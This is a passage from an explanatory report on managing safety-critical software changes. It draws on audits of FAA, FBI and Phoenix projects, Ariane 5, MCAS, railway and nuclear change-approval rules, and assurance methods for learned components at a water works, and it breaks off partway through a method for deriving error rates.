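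The Host computers at the en-route centres went longest without replacement, and their successor was En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM). According to AIN (2013), the FAA awarded Lockheed Martin the $2.1 billion ERAM contract in 2002 without competition. In 2004 GAO found ERAM on budget and on schedule, but called it high-risk because the code was growing and programmers were less productive than expected, both of which had been early signs of trouble at STARS. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Reforms Have Not Achieved Expected Cost, Efficiency, and Modernization Outcomes* (2016) puts the eventual delay at nearly four years and the extra cost at over $400 million, after software failures in testing and deployment.

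One cause was that the FAA accepted immature software from the contractor, under a policy that did not properly define acceptance. Li had warned about ISSS in 1994 that a buyer who accepts a system before testing its key functions may have to pay for the corrections. GAO formally recommended that the FAA wait, but the restructuring made the advice moot. According to AIN, the FAA also paid the ERAM contractor more than $150 million in incentives while the project was at least $330 million over budget.

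### When splitting is not enough

AAS was already divided into five parts when it failed. The FAA called this a building-block approach, but most of the later parts were to be built on ISSS, so it had to meet their requirements as well as its own. GAO also complained in 1992 that treating AAS as a single project limited oversight by the appropriate officials. A useful test of a split is whether each part would still be worth having if the next were never delivered. The communications equipment and the scaled-back workstations both passed this test.

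After 2004 the FAA divided many of its large acquisitions into segments with separate budgets and schedules. It reported that major acquisitions between 2004 and 2012 came in 1 percent under budget and 11 percent behind schedule, compared with 38 percent over budget and 25 percent behind schedule before then. The inspector general accepted that smaller segments can help managers, but found that the FAA reported only on segments still under way, which left out earlier overruns.

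STARS is the clearest example. The FAA reported its segments since 2004 as on cost and on schedule, while the program's total cost grew from $940 million in 1996 to $3.7 billion by 2015, for fewer sites than first planned. Not all of the increase is overrun, because part of the total pays for newer technology and enhancements that weren't in the original budget, but separating the two takes some work. In another case, the FAA reported spending 24 percent less than planned on a type of airport radar, but it had bought 66 radars instead of 112, and each one cost 31 percent more.

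The DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed all 15 major FAA acquisitions under way in September 2013 and found that eight were over their original budgets, by a total of $3.8 billion, and eight were late. The auditors also criticized the FAA for buying several systems, including STARS and ERAM, through a "grand design" approach that would take many years to deliver, although federal guidance recommends shorter steps. So the FAA had split up its reporting more than its purchasing. An owner who splits a programme should keep one running account of cost, sites and functions against the first baseline, even when each segment has its own budget.

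### Two office systems with opposite problems

Official audits of two other government projects found different problems with scope. Neither system is safety-critical, so the audits are evidence about managing software projects but not about physical danger.

The FBI's Virtual Case File was meant to let agents manage investigations electronically. The bureau first planned to improve access to its existing applications, but after the attacks of September 2001 it decided to replace them with a new system. In *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005), the Justice Department's inspector general blamed the project's problems on poorly defined and slowly evolving requirements, weak contracts, unrealistic schedules and frequent changes of management. The FBI spent about $170 million on the system before abandoning it in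 2005.

Canada's government had the opposite problem with Phoenix, which replaced a 40-year-old system for paying federal employees. The Auditor General of Canada examined the project in *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The government had approved C$155 million to build Phoenix. When IBM estimated in 2012 that the work would cost C$274 million, the executives in charge removed or postponed functions, including one that processed retroactive pay, and reduced testing instead of asking for more money. They also cancelled a pilot that would have tried the system in one department first. Phoenix went live in early 2016, and tens of thousands of people received too little pay, too much or none at all.

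Like-for-like replacement means keeping everything that people depend on, so removing an old function changes the scope just as much as adding a new one. The government still owed its staff retroactive pay after it cut that function from Phoenix, a cut that a manager who had learned only to resist growth might have approved. When the FAA dropped electronic flight strips, by contrast, controllers still had the paper ones and knew how to use them.

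### How much of the failure was scope creep?

Requirements were only one of the causes GAO gave for the collapse of AAS. Li names an overambitious plan, poor oversight of IBM's software work, and requirements that the FAA changed or failed to settle. The inspector general adds a poor statement of work in the contract and criticizes the FAA for attempting research, development and production at the same time. FAA officials told GAO in 1990 that IBM's performance was the key factor, but IBM's project officials pointed to the FAA's indecision. Some people who wanted a separate corporation to run air traffic control blamed tight funding and federal purchasing rules. Li rejected both explanations, since Congress had provided about $2.6 billion of the $2.9 billion requested.

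GAO's $219.2 million for changed requirements and the two further changes that Li prices at about $100 million each add up to about $420 million if none of these costs overlap, roughly a quarter of the $1.6 billion by which the estimate grew between 1988 and late 1993. The share was larger early on. In 1992 GAO attributed the cost growth since the contract mainly to changing requirements, but the estimate had risen by only about $300 million by then. Most of the increase came later, as the FAA and IBM discovered how badly they had underestimated the software.

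A quarter is probably too low, because the price of a change often leaves out the delay it causes elsewhere. But some of the worst requirements were in the original specification, including the FAA's demand for no more than three seconds of downtime a year, and a strict freeze would have preserved them. Scope creep made AAS worse, but the original programme was probably already too ambitious.

Famous failures such as AAS, the Virtual Case File and the London ambulance dispatch system cannot show how often late requests do harm. People study them because they went wrong, and auditors rarely write about a project that accepted 50 late requests and finished on time.

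GAO's 2004 review is a little better in this respect, because it chose the seven FAA systems with the largest budgets rather than the seven worst. Poorly defined requirements caused growth, unplanned work or reduced performance in five of them. A satellite landing system gained 113 new requirements after the FAA approved the final list. The sample is still small, though, and comes from one agency. Across the federal government, GAO found that 11 of 16 selected IT acquisitions had changed their cost, schedule or performance goals during development. The agencies' reasons included delays in defining the scope, but also budget cuts, hiring freezes and technical difficulties.

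Flyvbjerg and Budzier, in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27 percent. One project in six overran by an average of 200 percent. Those projects alone contribute about 33 points to the average, so the rest, taken together, must have finished slightly under budget.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues extended the work to 5,392 projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022). They found that overruns follow a power law, which means extreme overruns are far more common than a bell curve would predict. A budget reserve based on the typical project will therefore be much too small for a bad one. They suggest that the cause is dependence between components, and they show in a computer simulation that a problem in one component can set off a chain of problems in others.

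This fits what happened at AAS, where a delay to ISSS held up most of what came after it. But an overrun is only the difference between the final cost and the estimate, so it doesn't show whether added functions, mistakes or an optimistic estimate caused it. A simulation can show that chain reactions are possible, but not how often late requirements start them. The data are a good reason to reduce connections between a replacement and anything new, but they don't prove that scope creep is the main reason IT projects overrun, and they provide little evidence about learned components in particular.

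### Rules for the replacement contract

The first rule is to freeze a baseline, an agreed list of what the new system must do, how well it must perform and which tests will prove it. The FAA let IBM start programming without such a list. The owner should let operators try prototypes before the freeze, and should question any performance figure much stricter than the present one. For example, a town would need a very good reason to require that its chlorine controls be down for no more than three seconds a year. The list also has to cover the old system's undocumented behaviour, or the replacement may lose a function that staff rely on.

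A freeze can't be absolute, because testers will find hazards and laws change. The second rule is therefore to set up a change board, a small group that has the authority to accept or refuse each request and must work out its full cost first. In March 1993 the FAA assigned a council under its Administrator to rule on ISSS changes that affected cost or schedule, and to meet at least every two weeks. The arrangement was reasonable, but it came more than four years after IBM had started work.

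The full price of a new function includes retesting. Suppose the town asks for the storm warning on its new control screens halfway through testing, and the supplier quotes £20,000 for the programming. The board finds that engineers would have to repeat 30 tests at £600 each. New procedures, training and changes to the safety case would cost £10,000. The project would also finish three weeks late, at £5,000 a week.

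full price = programming + repeated tests + documents and training + delay

= £20,000 + £18,000 + £10,000 + £15,000 = £63,000

The request costs more than three times the quote, and the town spends three more weeks relying on computers from 1998. The board should accept the change anyway if it fixed a hazard, but a useful extra can wait.

Refusing every extra will only work if people believe they will get another chance. The third rule is to give enhancements their own approval, budget and decision date. The town might set aside money for the storm warning now and decide on it after the new computers have run for a year. The replacement contract can include spare capacity and a documented connection for later use, but the supplier should not build any part of the warning. The managers also should not count the warning's benefits when they justify the replacement, because that would make the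 warning very hard to drop. The FAA's current modernization programme is divided in a similar way, with most of the new automation in a second phase.

The last rule is to have a tested way to drop each function. For each one on the list, the owner should know what staff will do if it arrives late or never works, and should test that plan before retiring the old system. If operators would have to do the job by hand, the trial should use a normal day's work and the usual number of people. Handling a month of retroactive claims this way could have taught Canada's pay executives a great deal. The trial is easy for the storm warning because engineers can switch it off, then check that the pumps, alarms and trip behave exactly as before and that an operator can still set the dose from laboratory tests.

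## Tracing what the change touches and how it must be approved

The managers' first idea, a program that sets the chlorine dose every hour, is harder to isolate than a storm warning because its output goes to equipment and routines designed for a human operator. Engineers have to find those connections before anyone can judge how risky the program is. In several industries, rules then determine how much outside scrutiny the change gets.

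### Four steps of change impact analysis

Change impact analysis traces those connections in four steps. Suppose the town's new control computers have been running for a year and copy everything the 1998 computers did.

The first step is to list what the existing system does and the assumptions it depends on. Besides the manuals and code, engineers should read old alarm logs and talk to operators and, if possible, the technician who maintained the old program. In this case, they find a rule that no manual mentions. Water takes about 45 minutes to pass through the tank and reach the instrument that measures the chlorine residual. The original programmer silenced the low-chlorine alarm for 45 minutes after every dose change so that it wouldn't keep sounding while a correction was still passing through the tank. Operators change the dose about twice a day, so the alarm is silent for about 90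 minutes a day. The programmer had assumed, without writing it down, that the dose would rarely change.

Next, engineers trace each signal from its source to everything that uses it, and note how often it updates and what happens if it stops. The learned program would write to the same setting as the operator. If it changed the dose every hour, each change would silence the alarm for 45 minutes, so the alarm would be off for 18 hours a day. A reviewer who checked either program on its own could easily miss this, since each works as intended.

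The third step is to mark which safety arguments no longer hold. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) set out a safety argument as a tree, with a main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. In one of their examples, the main claim that a device always reaches a safe state after an alarm depends on three smaller claims: engineers have translated the requirement correctly into logic, an automatic check of the design found no violations, and passing this check is enough to prove the main claim. If engineers alter the design, they have to repeat the check but may be able to keep the translation. The researchers built a tool that finds the out-of-date parts of such a tree and tried it on a family of medical devices.

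For the town's dosing program, the result might look like this.

| Safety claim | What supports it now | After the program starts |
|---|---|---|
| Badly over-chlorinated water does not reach the town | The hard-wired trip, which has its own sensor | Still holds |
| An operator soon hears about low chlorine | An alarm that is silent for about 90 minutes a day | No longer holds |
| The dose suits the river water | The operator's laboratory tests and experience | Needs new evidence |
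| Staff can set the dose by hand if the program fails | Daily practice | Holds at first, but weakens as staff lose practice |

The last step is to decide what to retest. Engineers repeat the tests that support every claim they marked, and the tests of anything that shares data with the changed part. They would test the low-chlorine alarm with hourly dose changes, cut off each of the program's inputs in turn, and test the trip again even though its claim still holds, because the test takes little effort and the trip is so important. They also need at least one test of the whole plant with the real equipment connected. Each retrained version of the model is a further change and needs the same treatment, unless the regulator has approved a class of updates in advance.

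The problem is larger for a company with many similar plants. A program with ten optional features can exist in up to 1,024 versions, and a change that is harmless in one version may cause harm in another. Murphy and colleagues' method analyses all the versions together, which would suit an owner like K-water better than preparing 43 separate safety cases.

### Ariane 5 and an assumption nobody rechecked

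The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

Ariane 5's inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement, was almost identical to Ariane 4's, particularly in its software. One part of the software aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that staff could halt a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without realigning the unit, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it for commonality. The board presumed that they were reluctant to change software that worked.

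The alignment software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The unit shut down its processor, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

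The engineers had done a kind of impact analysis. They had found seven variables that could cause a conversion error and had added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent and believed that those values would stay within range. But the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check that belief. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

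The omission also weakened the tests. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, but not with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers also ran many simulations of the complete flight. They had originally decided to include the real units, but used software substitutes instead. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this change, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

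This is a single accident, but the evidence about its cause is unusually good because investigators recovered both units and reproduced the failure in simulation. The accident also qualifies the case for like-for-like replacement, because moving unchanged software into new surroundings is a change, and even an exact copy needs its old assumptions checked. The first recommendation in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is to switch off the alignment function after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless it is needed.

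Ariane's software was conventional, and the failed conversion produced an error that engineers could have programmed the unit to handle. A learned component would be worse in this respect, because when it receives readings unlike its training data, it will usually return an ordinary-looking number with nothing to indicate a problem. The board wanted every critical device to come with a declaration of its limits, and a learned component needs one even more.

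### Language models as aids to tracing

Tracing a change through hundreds of requirements is tedious, and people miss things. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether large language models can help. The researchers tried five models with 64 versions of the instructions, then built the best combination into a tool that rechecks the requirements it did not flag the first time. On an industrial document that was new to the tool, it found 85.7 percent of the requirements that a change affected, and engineers had to review only 3.0 percent of the whole set. Given background documents about the field as well, it found 95.8 percent, and engineers had to review 3.4 percent.

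These results are good for so little reading, but if a change affected 28 requirements, the tool would miss about four without the background documents and about one with them. It also searches only written requirements, and the silent alarm rule at the water works was not in any of them. A language model might find that rule in the old source code, but these results don't test that.

*LOGIC* (Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier step, which is identifying the relevant changes when an engineer asks about only some of them. One revision of an aircraft's wiring can contain several changes made for different reasons. The researchers gave three language models 168 invented cases and scored how well they picked out the right changes, penalizing both misses and false alarms, with 1 for a perfect answer. In 96 cases the request contained a distinctive label, and a simple text search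 alone scored 1.0. In 12 cases the request described the change in other words, and the text search scored zero while the models scored between 0.50 and 0.64. The models got worse as the list of possible changes grew from 4 to 64.

In 24 of the cases, the correct response was to decline because the request was ambiguous or contradictory. Even with an added safeguard, each model gave an unsafe report in four of these, all among the six contradictory requests. The safeguard also lowered the models' answer rate on answerable requests by 16 to 27 percentage points. All three models are small enough to run on local computers, and the best models of 2026 would probably do considerably better.

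For now, it is sensible to use the model as a second check on what the change touches. Engineers should finish their own list before they look at the model's, because someone who starts from a plausible list may not look much further. Every item that appears on only one list is worth discussing.

### The six railway criteria

Once engineers know what a change affects, someone has to decide how much scrutiny it needs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) has one of the clearest procedures for this. It applies to technical, operational and organizational changes to railways in the EU. The Commission amended it in 2015, and ERA, the EU's rail agency, still presents it as the applicable regulation on its page *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*.

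The organization that wants the change, called the proposer, first considers whether it affects safety at all. If it does, and the country has no rule of its own for deciding what is significant, the proposer uses expert judgement on six criteria:

- **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case if the system fails, taking into account safety barriers outside it.
- **Novelty:** what is new to the railway sector, and also what is new to this organization.
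- **Complexity:** how complicated the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether the proposer would be unable to monitor the change throughout its life and step in when necessary.
- **Reversibility:** whether the proposer would be unable to go back to the earlier system.
- **Additionality:** how significant the change is when the proposer counts it together with all recent safety-related changes to the same system that nobody judged significant at the time.

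The last criterion guards against scope creep. If each of ten small changes raises the chance of a missed signal by 2 percent, together they raise it by about 22 percent, though none looks important alone. The regulation leaves the meaning of "recent" to judgement, so an organization that wants to apply the criterion seriously should keep a running list of changes since the last full assessment.

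If a change is not significant, the proposer only has to document why it judged the change that way and follow its own safety procedures. A significant change goes through a full risk assessment. The proposer identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable, by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has proved safe, or estimating the risk directly. An independent body then assesses the process and its results. This body can belong to the proposer's organization if it is independent and competent. Some significant changes also need authorization from the national safety authority under other EU laws.

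### Classifying the dosing program

The six criteria come from railways, but they are general enough to try on the town's water works. The proposed change is the learned program that would set the chlorine dose every hour. The town has already replaced its control computers, retuned the dosing controller and added a conductivity alarm to warn of storms, and it judged none of these changes significant.

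**Failure consequence** is high. In the worst credible case, the program sets the chlorine dose too low during a storm, and poorly disinfected water reaches the town. The hard-wired trip would not prevent this, because it only guards against too much chlorine. The low-chlorine alarm would usually stay silent, and even if it sounded, it would be too late to stop some of the water.

**Novelty** is fairly high because nobody at this works has experience of learned dosing, though it is not new to the industry, since K-water already runs it.

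**Complexity** is moderate. The program's connections are simple because it takes in a few readings and puts out one number, but no reviewer can read the rule that turns the readings into that number.

**Monitoring** is a smaller concern because staff can see the residual at all times and can take over the dosing. They still need a working alarm and some way to notice a gradual loss of accuracy.

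The change is also easy to **reverse**. Operators can go back to setting the dose themselves within minutes, as long as they stay in practice. The town has made this easier by replacing the computers first. If it had installed everything together and scrapped the old equipment, there would be no earlier arrangement to return to.

**Additionality** counts against the program. All three earlier changes affect the same dosing process, and the storm alarm and the program both depend on the conductivity meter. If the meter fails, the program could set the wrong dose while the storm alarm is also not working, a combined failure that could not happen with only one of the two changes in place.

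The regulation has no points system, so the managers have to weigh these answers themselves. The change seems clearly significant, and the consequence of failure alone is probably enough to make it so. A learned storm warning would be easier to treat as a minor change, because its failure would leave the works no worse off than today, unless operators had come to rely on it and stopped doing their own checks.

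The weakest point in the procedure is that the proposer, who usually wants the change, decides whether it is significant. An independent assessor is involved only if the proposer decides that it is. The written justification at least gives an inspector something to examine later.

### The eight questions for American nuclear plants

American nuclear regulation also leaves the first decision to the owner, but with more specific tests. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and the accidents that the owner has analysed. According to eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text as of July 2026, an owner can change the plant as the report describes it without prior approval only if the change leaves the technical specifications in the licence alone and the answer to all eight of these questions is no:

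1. Would it cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report evaluates?
2. Would it cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction?
3. Would it cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident that the report evaluates?
4. Would it cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction?
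5. Could it lead to a different type of accident from any in the report?
6. Could it lead to a malfunction of important equipment with a different result from any in the report?
7. Would the plant exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material?
8. Does it depart from a method of analysis that the report used to show that the plant is safe?

If the answer to any of the questions is yes, the owner needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Many changes never reach the questions because the owner first screens out those that do not affect a design function, how the plant performs or controls it, or the analysis behind it. Owners must record their reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. They keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

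Questions five and six are particularly hard to answer for digital upgrades. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with its own analogue controller, and the safety report assumes that only one will fail at a time. If the owner fits both with the same software, one fault can stop both pumps, as happened with Ariane's two reference units. The industry's guidance on the rule, NEI 96-07, has an appendix on digital changes that the NRC endorsed in 2020 with some clarifications. Under the appendix, owners can argue that the chance of a shared software failure is "sufficiently low", based on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience. If they can't show this, they have to work out what the shared failure would do and whether the safety report already covers the result. The guidance also covers upgrades that combine functions previously run on separate equipment.

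This argument would be harder to make for a learned component, because two copies of one model make the same mistakes on the same inputs, and a newly trained model has no operating experience.

The nuclear rule has no direct equivalent of additionality. It compares each change with a safety report that already reflects earlier changes, so as worded, it could allow every change in a series of minimal increases. The regular summaries give the NRC a chance to notice such a series, but nobody has to add up the changes.

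### Reused software in aircraft and air traffic control

In 2011, RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C for aircraft software and DO-278A for software in ground-based air traffic systems. They are not laws, but the FAA accepts DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software meets its rules.

DO-178C has five software levels, from A, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence. The standard treats reused software according to what has changed:

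- If developers modify the software, they review the safety assessment and trace the effects on other requirements and on connected components. They can use analysis of data flow, control flow and timing to find the affected area, which may be much larger than the code they edited, and they verify all of it again.
- If they install it in a different aircraft, they reassess its hazards there and may have to raise its level.
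- If they change the processor or the tools that build the software, they check which earlier test results are still valid and repeat the others.
- If the old evidence falls short of what the new use requires, they fill the gaps.

The second case resembles what happened with Ariane 5, whose engineers reused software that had worked on a different vehicle. DO-178C does not govern rockets, but a serious reassessment of the software in its new vehicle would have had to consider the new trajectory.

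DO-278A follows much the same approach for ground systems, with six assurance levels instead of five. It covers commercial off-the-shelf software in more detail, because air traffic systems use it heavily. Buyers often cannot see the source code or the original test records, in which case they need other evidence instead.

Both standards expect developers to trace code back to written requirements. Developers cannot trace each part of a learned model back to a requirement, which is one reason standards bodies are writing new standards.

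### MCAS, a function whose authority grew

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a change that grew beyond what its assessment covered. Its flight-control function, MCAS, used rules written by programmers and was not learned, so the case applies to learned components only as evidence of how organizations handle a function whose scope is growing.

Boeing first certified the 737 in the 1960s. For the MAX, it fitted larger engines further forward on the wing and found that the nose tended to rise in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The first version could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees, and acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when a sensor showed a steep angle to the airflow and the aircraft was under high g-force. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where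 it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees each time. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS.

Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, wrote in their 2019 final report that Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not as "major". This middle category did not require the more detailed failure analysis that "hazardous" or "catastrophic" would have. Boeing kept the rating for the more powerful version of MCAS. The rating assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included a faulty angle sensor, which would also set off several other alerts and distract the crew.

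The FAA was in a poor position to catch the mistake. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the enlarged version of MCAS, but key certification engineers said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents. The panel recommended that regulators assess changes to old designs from the top down, looking at the whole aircraft and its crew.

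In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. All 189 people on board died. Another 157 died in a similar accident on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Investigators of the Lion Air crash also found faults in maintenance, crew performance and training, so the assessment was not the only cause. But a faulty sensor should not have been enough to leave a crew fighting for control of the aircraft.

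Additionality alone might not have helped, because it counts earlier changes already classified, and MCAS grew within a single project. Owners should therefore repeat the classification whenever a function gains authority, even if the function is not yet in service.

The same growth could happen at the water works if someone changed a single number in a settings file, without retraining the model or editing its code. Suppose the town first allows the program to reduce the operator's dose by up to 0.1 milligrams per litre. With the usual dose of 2.0 and demand of 1.2, the residual would be at least 0.7, and the measure of disinfection after 30 minutes would be 21 instead of 24. If someone later raises the limit to 0.4, roughly the same proportion by which Boeing enlarged MCAS, the measure could fall to 12.

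### Does heavy approval keep unsafe equipment in service?

Rules like these can also discourage owners from replacing old equipment. They apply when someone proposes a change, so an owner who leaves a failing computer in place does not have to answer the eight questions, although other rules cover ageing equipment. If approval is slow enough, continuing to run a computer that nobody can repair may look like the safest choice on paper.

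The older nuclear rule is reasonable evidence for this. Before the NRC revised it in 1999, owners had to request amendments for many changes that had little or no effect on the plant, and they withdrew some beneficial changes after learning that they would need an amendment. The present rule still doesn't let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another, so a new controller that greatly reduced one kind of malfunction but noticeably increased another would need an amendment even if it made the plant safer overall.

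Regulators respond mainly by varying the level of scrutiny. A small railway change needs only a written justification and the proposer's ordinary safety procedures, most changes at a nuclear plant need no prior approval, and the least critical aircraft software needs far less evidence than the most critical. This works well for like-for-like replacement of old equipment, provided the owner has checked the old assumptions.

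In July 2026 the NRC proposed going further by letting owners use calculated risk figures, such as the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase is minimal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that these figures would supplement the existing safety analysis. The proposal would also let owners change some methods of analysis without prior approval. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* reports that they would first need an acceptable programme for checking their methods and measuring the uncertainty. The NRC argues that an owner may currently need an amendment just for using a better tool than the one in its safety report. The NRC's chairman hoped that the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

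Using risk figures seems sensible for familiar equipment with a long failure record. It would be much less convincing for a learned component, because an engineer would have to guess the component's failure rate, and that guess could decide whether anyone outside the company reviewed it. The change in how the NRC treats methods of analysis has a similar weakness. Power Magazine describes it as a shift from reviewing individual models to reviewing the process that owners use to establish the models' credibility. That would save a lot of work, but owners can still approve a bad model when they follow a good process.

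Graded scrutiny depends on getting the grade right. Boeing's low rating of MCAS removed the requirement for the analysis most likely to prove that rating wrong. One precaution is to have someone outside the project check the classification, even when the change is rated minor. For the town, this might take an engineer from a neighbouring water company a day or two. The engineer should also see an estimate of the risk of waiting, so that the ageing equipment gets the same attention as its replacement. The new control computers could then go ahead quickly, with a check for oddities such as the silent alarm, while the dosing program goes through a full assessment without delaying them.

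## Gathering evidence that a learned component is safe enough

The full assessment of the dosing program needs evidence for the claims that the change put in doubt, most importantly the claim that the dose suits the river water. For the new control computers, the town can rely on checks that software engineers have used for decades. Some of those checks also work for a learned component, but others would produce a lot of paperwork from which the managers would learn little about safety. Aviation engineers have worked out the differences in the most detail, so much of the evidence in this section comes from them.

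### What survives of ordinary software assurance

Engineers rarely try to measure how often conventional software fails. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation's software standards deliberately leave out failure probabilities and require rigorous development instead. The reasoning is that software fails because of human mistakes, which careful work finds. Learned components affect four of the usual checks in different ways.

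Learned components weaken tracing more than any other kind of evidence. When developers trace conventional code to requirements, they also find any code that no requirement calls for. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that people cannot interpret the numerical weights in a deep neural network, so developers cannot trace them directly. Suppose the dosing program is a small network with 500 weights. Hundreds of those weights together raise the dose when the river turns cloudy, and the same weights also affect the response to temperature. Developers can still trace the requirement to training records and tests, but this won't reveal behaviour that no requirement calls for.

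Structural coverage measures how much of the code has run during testing. If a conventional program has a branch for very cold water and no test uses very cold water, the coverage report shows the gap. But a neural network does much the same arithmetic for every input, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. Decision trees, which K-water uses, do have branches. Coverage can show that each one ran, but not whether the training algorithm put the boundary between "cold" and "mild" at a sensible temperature. Researchers have also tried counting the neurons that a set of tests activates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such measures provide limited evidence about the safety of the whole system, as do tests based mainly on a model's accuracy.

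Learned components are also hard to review by reading. A careful reader of the 1998 program could have found its hidden alarm rule, but nobody could find an equivalent quirk by reading 500 weights. People can read a small decision tree, but not several hundred trees voting together. Engineers can investigate particular mistakes with explanation methods, such as heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced an answer. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects developers to add other safety measures where they cannot fully explain a model.

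Pai notes that a trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for an identical input, so engineers can reproduce a failure and study it. But they can't safely assume that the model will handle similar inputs correctly. If a programmed rule is correct at 10 and 12 degrees, an engineer can read the rule to see what it does at 11, whereas a learned model has to be tested at 11 as well.

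Repeatability also depends on keeping the model fixed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a supplier may update a model outside the owner's control, so the owner is no longer running the version that engineers assessed. Moving a model to different equipment can also change its results, as NESO's forecasters found when their programs gave different results on local and cloud computers. The town should therefore keep its own fixed copy of the model and repeat the tests on the computer that will run it.

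Most ordinary checks still work for everything around the model. The code that reads the sensors, performs the model's arithmetic and sends out the dose is conventional software, so engineers can trace and review it as usual. The plant-wide hazard analysis also stays largely the same.

### New kinds of evidence

EASA calls the work that fills the gaps "learning assurance." Much of it consists of setting requirements for the data and checking the finished model against targets.

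Requirements for data should be specific enough for an assessor to check. For the dosing program, one might be that the training records include at least 200 hours with the river below 4 degrees, spread over at least three winters. Another might be that every chlorine reading comes from an instrument that staff had calibrated in the previous month. Developers also need separate records for training and testing, and should assign each storm or season entirely to one set instead of picking hours at random. Conditions at two o'clock on a wet afternoon are very similar to those at three o'clock, so training a model on one hour and testing it on the other would make the test too easy.

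The data and tests also determine the operating envelope. A list of ranges is a start, but it can include combinations of conditions that the data doesn't cover. The town's records may include cold, clear water in winter and warm, cloudy water in summer. Cold, cloudy snowmelt would then fall within both ranges even though the program had never been trained or tested on anything like it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a process for defining envelopes and applies it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system that includes a neural network. The resulting envelope was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use.

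Robustness tests check whether small disturbances cause large changes in the output. Engineers might shift each sensor reading by the instrument's known error, alone and in combination, and then freeze a sensor at its last value. If a shift of 0.2 degrees changes the chlorine dose by a quarter, something is wrong. Pai argues that failures of this kind usually come from defining the envelope too narrowly. A works with ageing sensors will get odd readings, so the test data should include them.

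Some evidence can only be gathered once the system is in use. EASA (2026) advises regulators to ask how an operator will detect falling performance, drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour at that stage. It also suggests asking what the system should not be used for, which is worth writing down before anyone depends on the system.

### From a hazard to an error rate

None of this establishes how accurate the program has to be. Developers often choose a target such as 95 percent because it sounds high or because an earlier model achieved it. Pai's method starts from the harm and works back to the model's allowable error rate.

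Pai's example is a system that helps pilots to avoid closed areas of an airport. A camera films the view ahead as the aircraft taxis, a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the crew when it finds one. The pilots are supposed to see the signs anyway, so the warning is an extra precaution. The method has five steps:

1. Assessors decide how serious a missing warning would be. They rate it as minor, which in aviation guidance allows an average of one failure in 1,000 flight hours.
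2. They divide that allowance among the parts of the system with a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could lead to the hazard. After an adjustment for the number of signs on a typical flight and its length, the sign detector may miss two signs in 10,000 taxi operations.
3. Engineers describe how the detector reaches a decision. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign only when the network misses it in seven or more images.
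4. They calculate how often that would happen.
5. They work out how many test images they need to measure the network's error rate accurately enough.

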